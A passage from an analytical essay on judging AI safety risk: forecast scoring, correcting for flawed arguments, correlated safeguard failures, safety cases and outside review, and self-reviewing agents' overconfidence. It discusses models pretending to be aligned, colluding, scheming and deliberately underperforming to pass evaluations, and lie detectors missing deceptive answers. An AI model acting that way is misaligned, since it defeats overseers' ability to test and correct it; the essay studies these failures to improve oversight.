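The team's 31% forecast will score about 0.10 if the detector misses its target and 0.48 if it meets it, but neither score would show whether 31% was a sensible figure. To learn how good its judgement is, the team needs to make many forecasts that it can check soon, such as whether the detector will catch at least 18 of the 20 lies that testers plant next month.

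The 0.25 score from always saying 50% is also easy to beat when most outcomes go the same way. If one detector in ten succeeds, a forecaster who always says 10% will average 0.09. A forecaster who averages 0.15 on such questions has done better than always saying 50%, but worse than repeating the historical rate.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Now suppose the detector has met its target, and the company writes a report concluding that the agent has only a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm over the next year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the chance of harm if the argument behind it is sound. The chance that matters also includes the cases where the argument is wrong:

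> P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if unsound) × P(unsound)

If the argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, and the risk would be 20% in that case, then

> P(harm) = 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.011

The risk is about 1.1%, eleven times the reported figure, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the company refined its analysis until the reported risk fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, the total would fall only to about 1.0%. Halving the chance of a flaw instead would reduce the total to 0.6%.

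The 20% is the hardest number to choose. A reasonable guide is the risk the company would have assigned to the agent if nobody had offered the argument.

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by dividing it into its theory, its model and its calculations. For the detector, the theory is that lying leaves a recognisable trace in the agent's internal activity. The model includes the assumption that the audited answers resemble the rest. The calculations include the code that counted the alarms. If the theory has a 98% chance of being right, the model 98% given the theory, and the calculations 99% given both, the whole argument has a 95% chance of being sound.

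The historical record suggests that 5% is not too large an allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though these were mostly rounding and copying mistakes.

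Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty tends to raise an extremely low risk estimate rather than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. The same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. If a pessimist's argument implies a 99.9% chance of disaster, but it too has a 5% chance of being unsound, in which case the risk is 20%, the corrected figure is 95.9%. That leaves about a 4% chance of escape, instead of 0.1%.

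A second argument can lower the estimated risk. Suppose a separate analysis of the agent's limited access to customers' systems also gives a risk of 0.1% and has a 5% chance of being unsound. If the two arguments fail independently, there is a 0.25% chance that both are unsound, and the total estimated risk falls to about 0.15%.

### When safeguards fail together

That improvement depends on independence, and so does the common plan of protecting an AI system with several imperfect techniques. Suppose the company adds a second safeguard, a language model that reads the agent's answers and looks for lies. Each safeguard misses 10% of lies. For two techniques with the same failure rate p and a correlation ρ (rho) between their failures,

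> P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the failures are independent, ρ is 0 and both safeguards miss the same lie in 1% of cases. If ρ is 0.5, they both miss it in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of cases. The second safeguard then misses 55% of the lies that get past the first, although it misses only 10% of lies overall. If ρ is 1, the second safeguard catches none of the lies that the first misses.

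A team can estimate how correlated two safeguards' failures are by planting 1,000 lies and comparing which ones each safeguard misses. If each misses 100, about 10 shared misses would suggest independence, and 55 would suggest a correlation of 0.5. But this test won't detect a shared weakness that matters only for more capable models.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses of this kind among seven alignment techniques. They listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail and used the research literature to judge which techniques each condition would defeat:

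- Safety costs more than developers are willing to pay.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training on bad behaviour spreads to other behaviour.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

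Three of the techniques are inexpensive and fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers. Dung and Mai judged each vulnerable to five or six of the conditions, five of which all three share. A company that combines them therefore has less protection than three techniques with separate weaknesses would give.

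Other pairs of techniques share fewer weaknesses. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned. Representation engineering, which reads and changes a model's internal activity, is vulnerable to such pretence and to only one other condition on the list, dangerous generalisation. Debate is also vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, so that is the one weakness the two share. It is not yet known whether debate works in practice, and nobody has shown that the two techniques can be combined in a leading model.

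These are judgements about whether a technique could fail and include no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a correlation from them. Two techniques may share a weakness that almost never matters. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of its entries are doubtful. For example, they write that iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, may produce systems prone to deception and collusion, but their summary table marks the technique as safe from both. They also leave out monitoring and safety tests, which might fail in different ways from training methods.

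### Building a safety case and attacking it

A safety case sets out the whole argument for using a system so that others can examine each step. Its author starts with a claim about safety, divides it into smaller claims and supports each of those with evidence. For the coding agent, the top claim might be that the agent will not cause more than $1 million of damage in a year by deceiving customers. It could rest on three smaller claims:

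- The detector flags at least 90% of deceptive answers.
- Staff examine every flagged answer before a customer acts on it.
- The lies that escape are too few and too minor to cause more damage than that.

A critic then looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step in the argument if they were correct. An obvious defeater for the second claim is that staff may stop reading carefully because most alarms are false. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie and the detector just meets its two thresholds, staff will see about eleven false alarms for every real lie. Another defeater, which would undermine the whole argument, is that the agent might mislead a customer with a series of true answers.

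The company can refute a defeater with evidence, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it as a remaining risk and explain why the risk is tolerable. Ignoring a defeater leaves the claim unsupported. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason whenever someone dismisses a defeater, and warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. For instance, a company could fill its list with weak objections so that its argument seems to have survived severe criticism.

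Even the numerical target in a top claim needs support. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a worked example whose top claim includes a target of 1 in 10,000. It lists as one defeater that nobody had derived this target or assessed how confident to be in it.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model could do this only if it was very good at acting unnoticed and also understood its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini did not meet both conditions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers challenged this argument, each working about a day a week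 for three months.

DeepMind's reasoning assumed that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. The reviewers found counterexamples in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software mistake cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike example is a good counterexample. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss falls short of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe financial harm.

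They also judged that the tests gave moderate support for the claim that Gemini performs poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support for what DeepMind needed to show, which was that Gemini lacks the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

The reviewers set out to show that Gemini was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias toward seeing it as safe. A long list of objections from people with that aim doesn't show that it was dangerous. They also judged the argument by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to make one or had published it only as research.

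### Putting numbers on a safety case

A board that reads such an argument will want to know how confident to be in its conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work this out for a published template arguing that an AI system would not significantly help cyberattackers. To do so, they needed a probability for each of the template's eight defeaters.

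Barrett and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their 50 experts were copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, each playing a role such as economist or policy analyst, and they went through up to five rounds. The team first tried the panel on 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. On those questions, the panel was better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus.

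The panel gave seven of the eight defeaters a probability between 62% and 73%. For example, it gave a 67% chance that developers have too little incentive to shut a system down, and a 66% chance that evaluators under pressure bias the tasks they set. It gave the eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, a 19% chance.

When Barrett and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates varied by only four to seven percentage points. This shows that the method is repeatable, but not that it is accurate. Fifty copies of one model may share the same mistakes, whatever roles they play. A template is also deliberately unfinished, and its writers would expect to remove many of the defeaters in a real case.

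Barrett and colleagues then calculated what it would take to be 95% confident in one small part of the argument. This part has seven components that must all be right. If they are independent and equally reliable, each needs a probability of

> 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in a component such as the claim that executives would take a profitable system offline within a day. The whole argument has many more components, so each would need even higher confidence.

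The total also falls with every extra assumption a company writes down. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend using such numbers to compare versions of an argument or find its weakest part, not as a trustworthy measure of overall confidence.

To counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, they advise dividing the work. The developer argues for safety, as a defence lawyer argues for a client, while other people look for flaws. The team attacks its own argument first, followed by colleagues who did not work on it and then outsiders. A checklist for each stage covers whether anyone has looked for evidence against the claim and whether results that seem to support it have another explanation. In one of its examples, a team that wants to show that its model can't hack notices that it has chosen an unusually difficult test and replaces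 it with an easier one.

Barrett and colleagues hope the opposing biases will largely cancel out. That will happen only if the two sides have similar access to the evidence. A developer with a year of test results can usually out-argue a critic who has seen only a summary.

### Training, premortems and outside review

Experiments show that some of these habits change people's judgements, though usually modestly. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) pooled 54 randomised trials of training people to resist biases, with 10,941 participants in total. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, so about 60% of trained people would do better than the average untrained person. But *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports medium to large effects from a single session with a computer game or a video.

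A four-year forecasting tournament provides more realistic evidence that training improves forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that participants given less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those of untrained participants. That would turn a score of 0.25 into about 0.23, which is a large gain for so little training but not enough to correct a badly mistaken forecaster. The questions were about geopolitical events whose outcomes people could check. Nobody knows whether the benefit carries over to questions about superhuman AI, where forecasters may have no results to learn from for years.

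Another remedy is to consider the opposite, by asking how a conclusion might be wrong. In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. *The premortem* (Collins) describes an experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's drawbacks, or listing both its advantages and drawbacks. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also reports a large effect, 0.81 standard deviations, but with only 53 students divided among three groups. In a second experiment, doing the premortem in groups lowered people's confidence no more than doing it alone.

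Lowering people's confidence makes their estimates more accurate only if they were overconfident. These experiments did not test whether the plans would have worked, so they can't show that the new estimates were more accurate. A premortem might make a team that already underrates its detector even less accurate. Such a team should spend as much time imagining how the detector could succeed as how it could fail.

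A premortem's effect on confidence may not last, either. In the lockdown experiment, confidence rose again after the students thought of solutions, and it rose most among those who had done the premortem. That was reasonable if the solutions were good. But a safety team that lists ten ways its detector could fail, and then a fix for each, may feel reassured before it has built any of the fixes.

Premortems can also encourage excuses. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer tested them on 2,345 people who were predicting basketball and football results, pursuing health goals or solving anagrams. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports that the exercise reduced confidence, but that participants blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to try to improve their results. A team that imagines its detector failing might similarly write "attackers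 found an unforeseeable trick" and change nothing. Its leader could ask each person for at least one cause that the team could remove this month.

The evidence for outside review consists of individual cases, so it can't show how large the effect is. In one case, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

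METR found the survey evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion that the risk was low. Its own tests had since provided better reasons to think so, as had the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. A reviewer who wanted to embarrass the company or reassure the public could have reported only one of these two judgments.

Outside review works less well when the reviewers can't see the evidence. METR had access to unpublished material, but DeepMind's reviewers had little contact with the company and had to guess which teams would use the model and who would supervise it.

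### AI agents that judge their own work

AI companies want models to do more of their safety research, and the quickest way to check that research would be to ask another copy of the model. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of checking on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent wrote a solution, a second agent built on the same model examined it and estimated the probability that it was correct. In a variation, the second agent was told to look for bugs first.

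| Model | Actual success | Estimate after ordinary review | Estimate after looking for bugs | Brier score, ordinary review | Brier score, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Looking for bugs helped every model, but every score in the table is still worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always saying 50%. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed solutions were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful ones were below 30%. Ordinary overconfidence would produce this pattern even if the agents had no desire to succeed.

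In one task, an agent had to make an online library include a certain identifier in its search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and estimated an 85% chance that it was correct. The bug-hunting reviewer estimated 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and the solution did fail.

A good reviewer should do that, but it does not fully explain the better scores. Looking for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on correct solutions and 12 points on incorrect ones, so GPT became more cautious without getting better at telling them apart. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on correct solutions and 16 on incorrect ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The larger drops on incorrect solutions suggest that looking for bugs helped these two models tell the difference, but with so few tasks this could be due to chance.

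Growing doubt was no more reliable than confidence. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of success partway through the work, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate. The estimates fell slightly more on tasks where the agent went on to succeed.

Using different models did not solve the problem. When the three models judged the tasks in advance, they agreed in 87% of cases on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs in finished solutions, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. A company that treated the models' agreement as three independent reviews would have been badly misled.

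Newer models may judge their work better. Models trained specifically for reviewing may too, since Kaddour and colleagues changed only the instructions. Programming is also one of the easier fields for checking answers, because a solution either passes or fails its tests. Much alignment research has no such test, so a reviewing model has less evidence to judge by and its mistakes are harder to notice.

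A statistical correction based on the actual results removed nearly all of GPT's miscalibration and worked much better than asking GPT to look for bugs. A company could correct its reviewing models this way if it had enough past tasks with known outcomes. For research on supervising systems that people can't check, the company would first have to find similar enough tasks with known answers.

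## How strictly to keep the two judgements apart

Scoring forecasts against results, or correcting a model's estimates with its past record, makes sense only if estimates ought to depend on evidence alone. Philosophers have disagreed about that since Clifford's time. Some think that how bad a mistake would be should affect what people accept, and others think confidence is sometimes justified because it helps bring about success. Companies and regulators take a side in this dispute whenever they decide how much evidence of safety is enough, and so do people who say that pessimism about AI makes AI more dangerous.

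### Clifford's rule

Clifford concluded from the story of the shipowner that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. He meant this to cover gloomy beliefs as well as hopeful ones. In his second story, some people on an island suspect a religious minority of taking children from their guardians to teach them its doctrines. They publish grave accusations against respected citizens. A commission investigates and finds the accused innocent, on evidence that the accusers could easily have found. The accusers were sincere, and the harm they feared would have been terrible, but Clifford holds that they had no right to their belief, even if a better inquiry later proved the accused guilty. Similarly, someone who predicts disaster from AI without looking at the evidence has no right to that belief, even if the disaster comes.

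Clifford was so strict because he thought careless belief spreads. If a man believes things because they are comforting, his friends learn to tell him comforting things, and so "the credulous man is father to the liar and the cheat". If a manager never questions welcome test results, her staff will probably bring her more and more of them.

People who now defend the strict view usually state it in terms of probability, saying that confidence should match the evidence, whatever anyone hopes or fears. Hopeful and gloomy estimates therefore need equal scrutiny, and a 90% chance of catastrophe is the same claim as a 10% chance of escape. Alarming the public can do harm, which is a reason to word an estimate carefully but has no bearing on which number is right. Because of that harm, some people would still ask more of a writer who publishes a 90% chance of catastrophe than of one who publishes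 a 10% chance.

The rule's weak point is that Clifford doesn't say how much evidence is sufficient. A researcher can avoid part of this problem by giving a probability, such as 95%, without deciding whether that counts as belief. But a company must either release its model or hold it back, so it still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Letting the cost of a mistake set the standard

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

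Suppose two companies have built products on the same AI agent. One product helps studios write video games, and the other manages drug orders in hospitals. Both companies accept that there is a 5% chance that the agent's safeguards will fail badly in the first year. Each company counts a successful release as a gain of 1. A failure would do 5 units of harm in the game studios and 100 in the hospitals. The expected values are

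> games: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70
>
> hospitals: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05

The first company should release its product and the second should not, although they agree completely about the safeguards. In general, a release is worthwhile if

> chance of failure < gain ÷ (gain + loss)

which is about 17% for the games company and 1% for the hospital company.

The example also shows why the stakes should stay out of the estimate. Suppose the hospital company's engineers, who rightly want to stop their release, inflate the chance of failure from 5% to 30%. Their own company still makes the right decision. But if the games company uses that figure, it calculates 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 and cancels a release it should have made. And if the games company's engineers round 5% down to 0.5% because the stakes are low, the hospital company could use that figure, calculate 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 ×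 100 = 0.495, and release a dangerous product.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report the probability and let other people decide what to do about it, as the engineers should have done here. Rudner had anticipated this reply. To report 5%, the engineers must accept that the probability is 5%, which means deciding that they have tested enough. A team choosing between reporting on Friday and testing for another month has to consider how much harm an error would do.

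In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices scientists make during their research. One of her cases is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides at different times disagreed about how many showed tumours. People who grade AI tests face similar doubts. Suppose graders read 1,000 transcripts and find 30 that clearly show sabotage and another 40 that might. The rate is 3% if they leave out the doubtful ones and 7% if they include them. Douglas would let the graders consider whether overcounting or undercounting sabotage would be worse.

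In this case, the graders should report both numbers. Reporting every result gets harder with more choices, because ten choices with two options each give 1,024 possible results.

Douglas allows values to help a scientist decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but not to replace evidence. On her view, a lab could count doubtful transcripts as sabotage because a false alarm would do little harm, but it couldn't count them as harmless just because it wants to release the model.

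Critics of this approach object that it lets wishful thinking back in. If values may set the standard of proof, a person can set it so high for unwelcome conclusions that no evidence will ever meet it. In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson answers that the danger comes from dogmatism, and that values are acceptable in research as long as they don't settle the result in advance. She is right, but an outsider needs a way to tell a cautious standard from a dogmatic one.

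One way is to work out what the standard implies about how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a manager says that she will delay a release only if she is 95% sure that the model is dangerous. She would then release a model that had a 94% chance of being dangerous. That standard makes sense only if a needless delay would be about 19 times as bad as releasing a dangerous model (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). Few managers would defend that ratio once they saw it written down. A critic who would block a release over a 0.1% chance of danger must likewise think that a dangerous release would be about 999 times as bad as a needless delay. That is reasonable for some systems, but not for a video game tool.

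### When confidence helps to bring success about

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, answered Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He pointed out that people want to find the truth as well as avoid error, and that someone who never believes without proof will miss some truths. He allowed belief without proof only when the evidence can't settle the choice, both beliefs are live possibilities for the person, something important is at stake, and suspending judgement amounts to choosing one side.

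James's best argument concerns cases where believing something helps make it true. A man who refuses to believe that an acquaintance likes him until he has proof will be so stiff that the friendship never starts. A few robbers can loot a train because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists and doubts that the others will back him up. If the passengers trusted one another, they would rise together and nobody would try to rob trains. James also wrote about a climber who can escape only by a dangerous leap and is more likely to make it if she believes she can.

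Suppose that the climber's chance of making the leap is 30% plus half her confidence.

| Her confidence | Her real chance |
|---|---|
| 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 75% |

Only the climber who is 60% confident estimates her chances correctly. The timid climber underestimates hers, so a pessimist who ignores the effect of confidence makes a factual error. Much of what James says therefore fits within Clifford's terms. The effect of confidence is part of the evidence, and including it raises the estimate the evidence supports from 30% to 60%.

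The last row is a harder case for Clifford, because a climber who believes more than the evidence supports is more likely to survive the leap. If the leap is her only way out, it is hard to say that an accurate belief would serve her better. But suppose she could also take a path with an 80% chance of survival. If she is 60% confident in the leap, she takes the path, but if she is 90% confident, she jumps and cuts her chance of survival to 75%. The exaggerated belief helps only when she has no alternative left, and people choosing between safety techniques usually have alternatives.

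Some situations allow more than one accurate belief. Suppose a team's members will work much harder if they are at least 70% confident of finishing a monitoring tool on time. Their chance of finishing on time is 80% with the extra work and 20% without it, so they would be right to be either 80% or 20% confident. The evidence doesn't favour either belief, and wanting the tool is a good reason to prefer the hopeful one. This is the strongest case for James, but even here nobody has to believe more than the evidence supports, because a team that is 80% confident does have an 80% chance.

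Experiments can test how often confidence has so large an effect. In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) found that making people more optimistic about a task led them to persist longer but improved their performance less than other people had predicted. A discouraged alignment researcher may well do less, as one told Ladish. But morale can also come from thinking the work is worthwhile even with a 10% chance of success, or from liking one's colleagues. And a finished lie detector will catch the same share of lies however people feel about it.

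Confidence can also help a project get funded, since donors prefer projects that sound likely to succeed. Suppose a donor can fund only one of two projects. If funded, project A would have a 20% chance of producing a useful technique, and project B a 40% chance. If A's leaders sincerely believe their chance is 60% and persuade the donor, their belief raises A's chance of success but lowers the chance that the donation produces a useful technique from 40% to 20%. The same happens if they win the money by exaggerating how doomed everyone is without their project.

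Some writers would rather leave the odds out. *AI Options, not 'Optimism'* argues that odds are for spectators and that participants should look for options. It recommends planning for futures in which people can steer superintelligence, on the grounds that nothing else will matter if they can't. That assumption is sensible for deciding what to do with a steerable superintelligence, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to build superintelligence this year or wait, because that choice depends mainly on how likely people are to be able to steer it.

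### Text about misaligned AI

A newer version of James's argument concerns AI models themselves. Developers train language models on text that includes stories about murderous machines and essays that predict AI will deceive people. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that a model could learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way.

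Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying how much of the training text discussed AI systems that behave well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The effects shrank but persisted after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

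This is good evidence, because the researchers controlled the text and compared models that were otherwise alike. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a leading commercial model, which is far bigger and goes through much more training afterwards. The documents were also synthetic, and the researchers added many of them. The effect of one more gloomy essay on the internet is probably tiny.

Even if the effect is large, people wouldn't have to become more optimistic, because a model learns from text and has no access to the writers' private beliefs. A researcher who expects disaster can generate a million stories about honest AI systems and add them to the training data. Turner's own proposals include filtering out the harmful text and adding more text about AI that behaves well. Developers could do this and still leave the gloomy essays available for people to read.

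The finding is evidence about how training works, so it should change some estimates. If gloomy text makes models worse and hopeful text makes them better, a forecaster should expect somewhat more misalignment from companies that train on gloomy text unfiltered, and somewhat less from companies that add hopeful text. Anyone who thought alignment training could only ever be superficial would also have to explain why hopeful text improves models.

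Many people, especially those tired of warnings about AI, would welcome the claim that the warnings cause the problem. The claim's appeal is a reason to check it carefully, but not to reject a controlled experiment.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

A person can try to keep her hopes out of her estimates. An organisation can also give the two judgements to different people, so that those who estimate the risk don't decide whether to accept it. The space shuttle Challenger is the best-known example of what can go wrong. It broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

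The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and set out his own conclusions in an appendix to its report. *The duty of inquiry*, a blog post that compares NASA's managers with Clifford's shipowner, recounts that he found estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranging from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from the working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

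The failure record of earlier rockets was very different. Feynman cited a safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. They said that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability *was* close to 1 or that it *ought* to be. The officials had treated a reason to want the shuttle to be safe as evidence that it was.

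Each safe return also made the next launch seem more acceptable to officials, even though on several flights hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case the erosion had gone a third of the way through a ring, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were never meant to erode, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

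The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying because cold weather might stiffen the O-rings. NASA managers challenged the advice. In a private discussion at Thiokol, a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then approved the launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been made to prove it was unsafe to fly, when they normally had to prove it was safe. In Rudner's terms, the managers changed the standard of proof after learning that the evidence was unwelcome.

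The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of them. If the risk of loss were 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights would be about 39%, compared with about one in a million if the risk were 1 in 100,000. The actual loss rate was about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was, if anything, slightly optimistic.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They might have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep the money coming, or they might have sincerely believed the figure, which would show an almost incredible lack of communication with their own engineers. In the second case, splitting the work between engineers and managers would not have helped, because the engineers' estimates would never have reached the people who made the decisions. Feynman's simple remedy, according to his later memoir,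 was to ask three engineers and their manager to write down, separately, the chance that an engine failure would end a flight. The engineers' answers were around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager at first said he could not quantify it, and when Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000.

### Separating risk assessment from risk management

Three years before the accident, the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Critics at the time were accusing government agencies of bending the science on chemicals such as formaldehyde to suit their policies. The report told agencies to distinguish clearly between risk assessment, which means estimating how much harm a substance would do, and risk management, which means deciding what to do about it. Agencies were to consider costs, politics and public opinion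 only in risk management.

The report advised against moving risk assessment into a separate organisation, although it is often remembered as having strictly separated scientists from officials. It also recognised that science alone can't complete an assessment. If the only data come from rats given high doses, someone has to decide how to extrapolate to people who receive low ones, and several methods may be plausible. The committee listed about fifty points at which assessors might have to make such a choice. It wanted agencies to write guidelines for these choices in advance, so that nobody could pick a method because it gave the answer they preferred. An AI company could do the same by deciding before a test how to count doubtful transcripts and how to treat runs in which the model suspects it is being tested.

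The council's later reports brought the two sides closer together. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that officials and the people affected should help frame an assessment from the beginning, because experts working alone might answer a question that nobody needed answered. *Science and Decisions* (2009) complained that some assessments had taken many years, and recommended that assessors and decision makers first agree on which options to compare. It still distinguished estimating a risk from choosing what to do, and warned against letting officials influence the results.

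Suppose an AI company's board is choosing between releasing a model to everybody, releasing it to 200 trusted customers and waiting six months. Testers who never speak to the board may spend all their time estimating the risk of the first option. The board should be able to ask for estimates of the other two, but not for a lower estimate of the first. It also should not be able to see the result early and suggest more tests only if it dislikes the number.

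### AI companies that assess their own systems

The leading AI companies test their own models, write their own safety reports and decide on their own releases, and they have a great deal of money at stake. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the two companies as trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous.

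In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), Mills cited more than two dozen sources who described a serious disagreement inside both companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

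An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. These answers are about what the companies will do and don't address the question that Challenger raises, which is whether executives and staff give different estimates of the same risk.

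The anonymous sources can't settle that question either. Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so two dozen of them could represent most of the staff or a small minority. Some evidence also suggests that the pattern at Anthropic is the reverse of NASA's. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan. Feynman's method would be a better test than either report. Before each release, a company could ask every engineer and executive who knows the system to estimate the chance of a specific failure, independently and anonymously, and give both sets of estimates to its board. If the executives' estimates were a thousand times lower than the engineers', the board would have to find out why.

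Employees who resigned in 2026 gave reasons that others can partly check. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, wrote that its staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first". By his account, they think no rival will act as responsibly as they will, so Anthropic has the best chance of building powerful AI safely. Anthropic's employees have an obvious motive to believe this, because it lets them see their jobs as a public service. In Bénabou's model, a group under such pressure can come to share a false belief without anyone intending it.

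The theory predicts that rivals will be less careful. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its report were followed. This is some evidence against the theory. It would be stronger evidence if the two companies' models were equally dangerous, but outsiders can't tell whether they were.

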